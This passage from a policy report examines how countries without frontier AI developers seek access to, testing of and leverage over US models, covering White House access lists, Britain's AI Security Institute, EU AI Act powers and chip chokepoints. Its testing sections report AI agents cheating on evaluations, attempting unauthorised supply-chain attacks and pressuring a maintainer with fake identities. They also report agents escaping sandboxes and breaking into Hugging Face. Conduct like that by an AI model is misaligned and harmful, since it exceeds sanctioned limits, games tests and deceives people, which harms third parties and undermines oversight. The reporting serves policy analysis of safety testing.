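A coalition of this kind would have suited Anthropic. An American order had taken away its newest products five days earlier, and an agreed list of foreign partners would have made another such order less likely. Middle powers would also have benefited, because they would have discussed the terms of access instead of learning about them on a Friday evening. But their access to models would have become part of a bargain about China, and a country that wanted to keep trading with both sides might have had to refuse that bargain.

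By early December 2026 no government had announced an allied access scheme. Macron's weeks had become almost six months.

### How "trusted partner" came to mean a company

The White House kept the phrase but applied it to companies. In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other entities could have the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had made that choice through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials choose only who gets a model early and let the company set the release date.

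In September there was still confusion about how to get onto the White House's AI whitelist, according to the headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it.

| Use of "trusted partner" | Who the partners are | Who chooses them |
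|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Not defined | Not defined |
| Évian plan, June 2026 | Countries or companies, by one diplomat's account | Never settled in public |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | A small group of early users | OpenAI, which told the US government who they were |
| White House list, from July 2026 | Companies and other entities | The administration, by unnamed accounts |

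This is harder for other governments to deal with than the chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its country groups and thresholds, and Singapore or Brazil can file comments on them. But there are no published criteria for a Brazilian bank that wants early access to a model, so the Brazilian government has no text to object to. It would have to ask someone in the White House, which favours countries whose officials already have contacts there.

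### What allies have received since

By September, US policy was to give allies access to new models after American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an unnamed senior official told Politico the government wanted to review each new frontier model and secure American systems before partners received it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 went only to "a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

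OpenAI has given European agencies more access. By 1 July the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, but was still trying to get Mythos, according to an Axios article reposted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed the foreign bodies that had been given the company's cyber models: NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber security agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry also uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

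The announcement does not specify which models each of them can use, and the models differ greatly. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two Daybreak tiers. Blue offers general-purpose frontier models for defensive work. Red adds models that refuse fewer risky requests and that OpenAI has trained to find vulnerabilities and test whether an attacker could exploit them.

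On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship GPT-6 Astra with these restricted functions. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and planned to admit all approved ones over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The article names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, all American, as early users. It is unclear which foreign governments, if any, can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, which would matter a good deal to poorer countries if their agencies are eligible.

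None of this is an agreement between states. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest, but its terms, as described in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), commit the signatories to guard technology such as American models without giving them a right to use it.

The known recipients are also a narrow group. Apart from Ukraine, every recipient on OpenAI's November list belongs to NATO or the EU. No country in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia or the Middle East appears on that list or among the fourteen names from June. Kenya, Egypt and Brazil were guests at Évian while the leaders discussed access, but there is no sign that any of them received it.

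### What a government can do with access

The most direct use of frontier models is defence. Poland's cyber emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. MikroTik issued fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA and the EU institutions' own emergency team reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. These examples come from OpenAI, which chose them to promote its product, but third parties confirmed the flaws.

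Access also lets a government check what others claim about a model. In June the Commerce Department treated the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that eight other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration. A government could repeat the comparison if it had the Amazon report and the models. Otherwise it had to decide which of two interested parties to believe, and a mistake could leave its networks exposed or lead it to restrict a harmless product. Britain was better placed than most because its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

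The value of the defensive use depends on when an organisation gets access. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, an organisation admitted in June had at least until December to repair its systems, while one admitted in December might have no head start.

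A country that gets access later is at a disadvantage even if it eventually receives every model. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on OpenAI's own test of how well a model exploits known flaws, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, so an agency one version behind has a noticeably weaker tool. The older model may still be good enough while attackers have nothing better.

### Does the power to withdraw access keep allies quiet?

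If a government relies on a model that Washington can switch off, it has a reason to avoid annoying Washington. It might drop a law that American developers dislike, or sign a declaration it would otherwise have refused. The events since June offer only limited evidence for this.

The European Union is the best case to examine, because it wanted Mythos and also has a law that American officials criticise. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June, while both of Anthropic's new models were still off. The signature is weak evidence of deference, because it required little of the EU, which had other reasons to want secure supplies of chips and minerals. A week later, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about Mythos. He also said, of the dialogue that the EU was preparing with Washington, that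 "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". So the Commission publicly refused to trade its laws for access while it was asking for access. It would face a harder choice if it had to fine OpenAI while ENISA was using the company's models to protect EU institutions.

In Britain's case too, losing access may have softened the government's tone, but it does not seem to have changed what the government wanted. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American testers had finished. The British government responded mildly, promising to keep working with the United States, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s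 testing of AI models* (2026). By then the British government was preparing to call for tougher security and international regulation of AI (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

Évian is weak evidence of deterrence, because access to models was at most one of several reasons for France to be careful. The joint statements did not address public guardrails on AI development, or many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products operate on their territory. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that France could have published separate declarations with the other members and the guests, without asking the United States to sign, and that it held back to avoid alienating Trump. But France had designed the agenda to avoid American objections on several subjects, including climate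 change and trade, and it was worried about Ukraine and about Trump leaving early, as he had the year before.

Some governments want a part in the decisions as well as access to the models. The UAE had more to offer Washington than most governments, but it was still asking for a role. Omran Sharaf, one of its assistant foreign ministers, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be "included in the process" so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

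Others are looking for substitutes. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments have concluded they will join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can, and "build around" what they can't. Cohere sells one of the alternatives, so he has a commercial interest in that view. Bitter makes a similar argument and cites public programmes such as the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA, but neither can be a response to the June directive. The EU announced InvestAI in February 2025, and PROQCIMA is a quantum-computing programme that began in 2024. How far a country could get with open-weight models or models built jointly by several countries depends on how quickly those models catch up with the frontier.

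The June directive was also a poor test of the threat, because the United States did not aim it at any ally's policy. It hit American customers as hard as foreign ones, and at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns. A recall that does this much harm at home is hard to use against, say, a Dutch or Korean law. Not sending a new model to a foreign agency does the United States far less harm and may attract no attention, as the launch of Mythos 5.1 shows. If Washington uses access to punish or reward particular governments, it will probably make some of them wait longer than others, and they may never learn why.

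The threat also grows as governments build these models into their defences. In June most of them had little to lose, because they had only just received a restricted model or were still asking for one. By November NATO was processing up to 300 billion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) a month on OpenAI's systems. Ukraine was using the company's tools to protect essential services under persistent attack. It would find it harder than the EU did to tell the US that something was not negotiable.

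## Does the ability to test models earn a country influence?

Some governments try to gain a say in AI rules by setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, to learn things about the models that others do not know. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release. It has clearly influenced the British government, but its effect on developers and on Washington is much harder to trace.

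### What it takes to test a frontier model

Only the developer can give testers access to a closed model before its release. An institute that has to wait for the launch can still warn users but can't affect the decision to release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has early access to leading models and claims "privileged access" to how companies develop them.

Testing also takes a lot of compute. Evaluators usually limit how much compute an AI agent may use on a task, and raising the limit changes the capability they measure, according to a study summarised in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. An institute that has only enough compute for short runs may therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

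Tests of hacking ability also need secure facilities. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a more serious incident that summer. During routine cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI responded with tighter limits on agents' internet access and with monitoring meant to block them in real time, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026). AISI lost control of a test despite having more than 100 technical staff, so a small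 new institute should probably not begin with hacking tests.

Those staff are hard to find and keep. Models cheated in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, so staff have to study what an agent did as well as its score. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. But GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules and slow security clearance, which can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

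### Britain's money and its agreements

In mid-2026, AISI had a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the UK government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

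The American centre has less money, but its government has jurisdiction over the developers and used that power in June to obtain Anthropic's promises on testing. Britain has had to rely on the developers' goodwill, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI signed a new memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

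In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions in addition to its advisory role. In reply, the minister stressed a commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Two of AISI's evaluations in 2026 concerned the models that worried governments most. In April it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text, and on simulated multi-step cyber attacks. Mythos Preview continued the improvement of earlier models on the challenges and did significantly better than they had in the simulations.

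The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, found that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that the victim gets from someone else. Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Have the findings changed any decisions?

The British government thinks the ability to test models earns a country influence. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions". This is plausible, but the government is judging its own institute. The institute's summaries of its published work up to late November 2026 do not credit any finding with delaying a release or changing a US decision. This omission is only weak evidence that the institute had no effect,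 because a developer that fixes a flaw before launch has little reason to announce who found it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published its evaluation. The published findings therefore came too late to affect the launch, though anything AISI told the company privately might have influenced it. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had strengthened Astra's protections because the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own framework.

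AISI has played a more visible part in one international text, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which it coordinated. The interim edition came out in May 2024 under Yoshua Bengio, who is now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. The report gives governments a common body of evidence, but they don't have to act on it.

The clearest effect has been on British policy. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global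 action*.

Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for international guardrails, including checks by independent experts. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he credits the institute, along with conversations with the companies and other leaders. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, so the letter cannot be the origin of his position, though it may have strengthened it.

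AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If the G20 adopted any of them, that would be much better evidence of influence than a letter to the institute's own government. But Britain has the presidency because it rotates among members, not because of its expertise. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Trump dismissed the need for such guardrails in September.

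### Testing by permission, and by right

The main weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer or its government can end it. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them, and by the end of that year they had jointly evaluated an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model before release. Despite the agreement, the White House asked in September 2026 that British testers wait for American ones. The request was short-lived, but Britain had no legal means of reversing it.

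Having tested a model also does not help a country keep access to it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a minister assured the House of Lords in June that AISI had been able to test Fable 5 and Mythos 5. British customers had already lost access to both models by then.

An institute that relies on companies to let it test their models may also go easy on them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI's publications give some reassurance, because it has released unflattering findings about companies whose cooperation it needs. It published the Astra results and, in October, an examination of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack during its own tests.

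Open-weight models are an exception, because an institute can test them without anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. AISI also found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government not invited to test closed models can therefore still study roughly what the frontier could do half a year ago, but by then attackers can download the same models.

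Unlike AISI, the European Commission has a legal right to evaluate models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. It may appoint independent experts. It can also request access to the model through the developer's interface, or to the source code, and fine a company that refuses.

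The EU's legal right to test models under the AI Act is harder to take away, because it stays in force even if the US government or a developer such as OpenAI becomes less willing to cooperate. But the Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it is of limited use before a model is released there, when AISI's access is most valuable. The Commission also needs the same specialists and secure facilities as any other tester. And if a US order forbade a developer to give foreigners access, the developer would have to break one government's law to obey the other's. It would be best to have both a legal right and a working relationship with developers, but the EU has only the first and Britain only the second.

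### The international network

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They chose research, testing, guidance and inclusion as their priorities, according to ANSA's *International network of AI safety institutes makes debut* (2024).

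The founders included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a country did not need a large laboratory to join. Having an institute did not guarantee membership. China and India have formed institutes similar to AISI, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes, but neither is a member.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the statement announcing the change emphasised cooperation on testing methods. Britain took over as coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. All ten founders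 were still members in July 2026.

Members also test models together to improve their methods. A joint exercise published in July 2025 tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. A year later the network presented its first best-practice guide at a meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guide builds on existing guidance, most notably a document from NIST, the US standards agency, so the members are partly expanding on an American text.

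Several middle powers have made their own contributions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details that could help an attacker. The 2026 meeting took place in South Korea, as did the 2024 summit whose statement on safety science led to the network. AISI's account of the 2026 meeting mentions no separate papers from Japan or from Kenya, the only African member.

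The network was still active in late 2026, with more guidance on testing agents planned, but AISI's blog had listed no newer publication from it by 25 November. It works on testing methods and does not decide whether a company may release a model. Its members could still gain some influence if regulators or large buyers come to require those methods. Singapore and Canada, which have no frontier developer to regulate, would then have helped define what counts as a good test.

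### Can a country borrow the capacity to test?

Software is the easiest part of testing to borrow. The AI Security Institute has published Inspect, its testing toolkit, and an Engineering Playbook that it recommends even to organisations starting from scratch. France's institute advises those with little money to work out first which decision a test is meant to inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. Neither the tools nor the advice gives a country access to unreleased models.

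Britain is also offering its experts. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. On 30 November Burnham opened AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. His announcement does not specify which countries qualify, or whether they would see results for unreleased models. Britain may not be free to share those results, since the developers provide the access.

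Borrowed tests are also designed around the lender's concerns. A British evaluation of hacking ability is useful to Kenya, but it is unlikely to show whether a health chatbot gives safe answers in Swahili. Kenya could find that out without early access by testing the finished product, as Singapore's institute proposes. For a country with a small budget, this may be a better first investment than a copy of AISI.

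The developers have offered another route, which is to embed outside evaluators in their companies. ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to doing this and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Burnham has also suggested embedding independent experts, and Dario Amodei's essay in November included independent evaluators among his principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

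An evaluator inside the company could see far more than a foreign institute that gets a model for a few weeks. But other governments would benefit only if that evaluator could report to them. At the committee hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If companies can still redact such evidence, a country without an institute will learn from embedded evaluators only what the companies let them publish.

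## What leverage does a country without a frontier developer have?

A country without a frontier developer needs someone else's permission to buy chips, use restricted models or test them before release. It has leverage when ignoring it would harm the interests of a superpower or a developer enough to make them change a decision. It can look for that leverage in a chokepoint its companies control, the rules of a market where developers want to sell, or a credible option to buy from someone else.

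### Who controls the chokepoints

Advanced AI chips depend on suppliers in several middle powers. Making them requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and wafers and other materials from Japanese firms. It also requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor and comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Brookings says the American technology industry depends on European, Japanese and Korean products of this kind.

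ASML has the strongest position because no other company makes its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each light source has more than 450,000 components, and only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors. Nikon of Japan is the only other maker of DUV immersion machines, an older type that prints less advanced chips. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has recommended an "ASML strategy" of occupying such chokepoints. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) describes the machines as a potential "weapon" for cutting any country off from advanced chips.

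### What the Netherlands got from ASML

The best test of this idea is the 2022–2024 negotiation in which Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments about it.

The United States moved first, restricting exports of 11 types of its own chip-making equipment in October 2022, at some cost to American firms. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch began to require licences for ASML's most precise DUV machines. That October, Washington claimed jurisdiction over less precise ones. American export rules usually cover a foreign product only if its American content exceeds a certain share. Washington set that share at zero for these machines when they were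 bound for advanced chip production, so a single American part was enough. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, which ended the American claim over those exports.

The interviews suggest that the Dutch did not do as well as they appeared to. An American official publicly called the restrictions on US firms a "down payment" to allies, and ASML kept selling to China for months after the deal. China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. But the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping. The US officials also had a stronger rule available from the start, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. They held it back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

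This is only one case, and former American officials may prefer to remember that nobody pressured them. The case also tested only one use of a chokepoint. Washington was asking the Dutch to withhold machines from China, and the Netherlands never threatened to withhold them from American customers or TSMC. Still, if American restraint came from Biden's view of allies, the Netherlands cannot count on it under another president. By December 2026, Congress was preparing to restrict ASML further over Dutch objections.

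### Why a threat to withhold supply can fail

If the Netherlands used ASML's chipmaking machines as leverage against the United States, it would be threatening a country ASML depends on. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Washington could stop production by blocking exports of the light source. Taiwan has the same problem because US export rules also apply to its advanced chips.

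Withholding supply also hurts the supplier. ASML spent €16 billion on its own suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so an embargo would eliminate Dutch jobs before American ones. The Dutch government may not fully control the company either. In 2023 ASML's sales to China surprised Dutch ministers, and according to one American official its chief executive blamed the government when Washington complained.

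Retaliation could extend beyond the chip industry. Brookings expects that the United States could respond even to a cooperative project among middle powers with conditions on AI chips, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security relationships. Security pressure matters most to Taiwan, which needs American support against China, and to South Korea, where American troops are stationed. Both would be risking their defence in a dispute over AI.

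A supplier usually loses leverage over time as buyers find substitutes. Nobody is close to replacing EUV machines, although Canon has worked for years on a method that stamps patterns onto silicon. Memory is easier to replace because the American company Micron also makes HBM. An open threat to cut off supply would speed up the search for substitutes, so a country can probably use it only once. American officials likewise feared that harsh rules would lead allies to design American parts out of their products.

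Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions:

1. The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies.
2. Losing the supply would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for as long as the dispute lasts.

With EUV machines the Netherlands meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, and it probably fails the third.

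Some writers therefore recommend using chokepoints quietly. The Tony Blair Institute treats them as a deterrent to keep in reserve. Brookings opposes using them to apply pressure at all, and sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that countries create more of that dependence by hosting data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access, adopting their models widely and buying their shares.

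This leverage depends on Washington weighing the costs before it acts. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that it will. He still thinks mutual dependence is the best available approach, but argues that no economic incentive truly binds an administration so volatile and so absorbed in domestic politics. The June directive supports his view, because the government issued it even though it shut out American customers along with foreign ones. A chokepoint seems to give more leverage over a government that plans ahead than over one that issues sudden orders.

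### What the EU can demand from developers

Rules for a large market are a different kind of leverage. A developer that wants European customers must accept European law, so the EU does not have to threaten to withhold anything it makes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, and some of the companies under review are Chinese, Arab48 reports.

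The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

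On 6 November the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that investigations were possible.

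Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during tests, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If a court accepted this reading, the EU would gain some authority over what happens inside an American laboratory, but only after a model had escaped.

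No fine or market restriction had become public by early December, so the law has mainly produced information so far. That information is useful because few other governments can legally require OpenAI to answer such questions. But developers may suspect that the Commission will ask questions without imposing fines or restrictions. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, which suggests the groups were not confident it would happen.

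### Do European rules change the model itself?

EU privacy law changed practice abroad because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI law will do the same. Christoph argues that it mostly won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full paperwork only for Europe, which is cheap once the model exists. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

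Both could be right about different duties. A developer can limit a training-data summary to Europe, but if it makes a model harder to misuse, it will probably apply that change for all customers. However, the code is voluntary, and there is no harmonised European standard for these models yet. The EU's most detailed safety requirements therefore bind only the companies that chose to accept them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

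Using market power also hurts the companies in that market. If the Commission blocked a model, European companies would lose it while their competitors kept it. A developer could also choose to delay its European launch and let its customers complain to Brussels. The EU's position is strongest when several comparable models are on sale, because a developer that stays away loses customers to one that complies.

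### What twenty jurisdictions have written into law

To find out how many other middle powers could use their markets in this way, Schwab and colleagues examined the legal texts of nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They counted each relevant section of a text as one provision, noted who had to do what, and recorded where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

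The search produced 101 instruments, from statutes to national strategies, containing 382 provisions. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none in force.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | What they mainly cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 26 | AI models and systems, including duties on model developers |
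| Brazil | 18 | Courts, elections and criminal conduct |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online safety and crime |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |
| Japan | 0 | Guidance and procurement terms instead |

Very few of these rules bind the companies that build the models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. The paper's detailed findings identify only two that require a developer to evaluate its model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, though its abstract mentions only the EU's. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

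The EU and South Korea also target different sets of models. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside South Korea's category. To press a developer jointly, two governments would first have to agree on which models they meant.

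The study is biased towards the EU because Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act. They counted legal requirements without measuring compliance, and they left out defence and national security. The number of provisions is also a poor measure of a law's strength, since one broad duty can matter more than ten narrow ones.

Guidance and recommendations can still affect behaviour when the issuer already has power over the recipient. The UAE central bank's guidance on AI has no statutory force, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, businesses at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation that commercial chatbots identify themselves as AI, but the chatbots now do so. Both measures apply to companies that use AI. They may influence a developer indirectly if enough banks and shops request the same feature, but they give Chile no way to examine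 how a model was trained.

### The swing-state argument

A country may also gain leverage by being able to switch suppliers. *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argues that middle powers that built AI capabilities together could respond to American restrictions by moving to open-weight models or European chip designs. The threat would encourage both superpowers to offer better terms. It has to be credible, so Brookings recommends using software that can move between suppliers and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

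In Tran's more elaborate version, a country's value comes from being trusted by both the United States and China. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and the two powers cannot reliably check each other's claims about AI, so authority moves to those who run audits, certification and disclosure. A technically capable state between them could delay its commitments, align with each side on selected issues, or translate between their rules.

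The evidence from Tran's three cases is mixed. India influenced the G20's agenda, and South Korea won exemptions for its chip plants in China, though the United States could withdraw them at will. Singapore publishes one of the few government testing toolkits that name specific attacks on AI systems, but there is no public sign that the United States and China rely on it to verify each other's models. The cases show that a country can keep its options open and win concessions, but none yet shows a swing state changing what either superpower requires of frontier developers.

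Washington may also try to make it harder for countries to swing between sides. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 signatories of the US AI Opportunity Statement. The draft warned that the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. If Washington enforced such a rule, Kazakhstan, which signed with both sides, would have to choose between them. An initiative made up only of middle powers might then count as duplicative too.

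### How far behind are open-weight models?

A country's threat to switch to open models is more credible the closer those models come to matching closed ones. Tran cites an older estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks. The latest finding, from the AI Security Institute in July 2026, is that the gap on cyber tasks is four to seven months and shrinking.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The UN panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of seven, an open model could handle tasks about two-thirds as large as the best closed model could. With a lag of seven months and a doubling time of four, it could handle tasks only about 30% as large. This comparison is rough because the lag comes from cyber tasks and the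 doubling time from software tasks in general.

A model half a year old is often good enough for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, and Brookings notes that Chinese ones cost very little to obtain. Such a model may not be good enough to defend a power grid against an attacker with a newer one. A ministry can therefore threaten to move its routine work elsewhere but may still be unable to give up the one restricted model its cyber agency wants.

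A country that switches to an open model still depends on other countries. It needs chips to run the model, and most of the best ones fall under American export controls. The next version may not be open, since Chinese developers are free to stop publishing. A country that switches because the American government is unreliable would then be relying on decisions by the Chinese government and Chinese developers.

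### Carnegie's four worlds

Whether each kind of leverage holds depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

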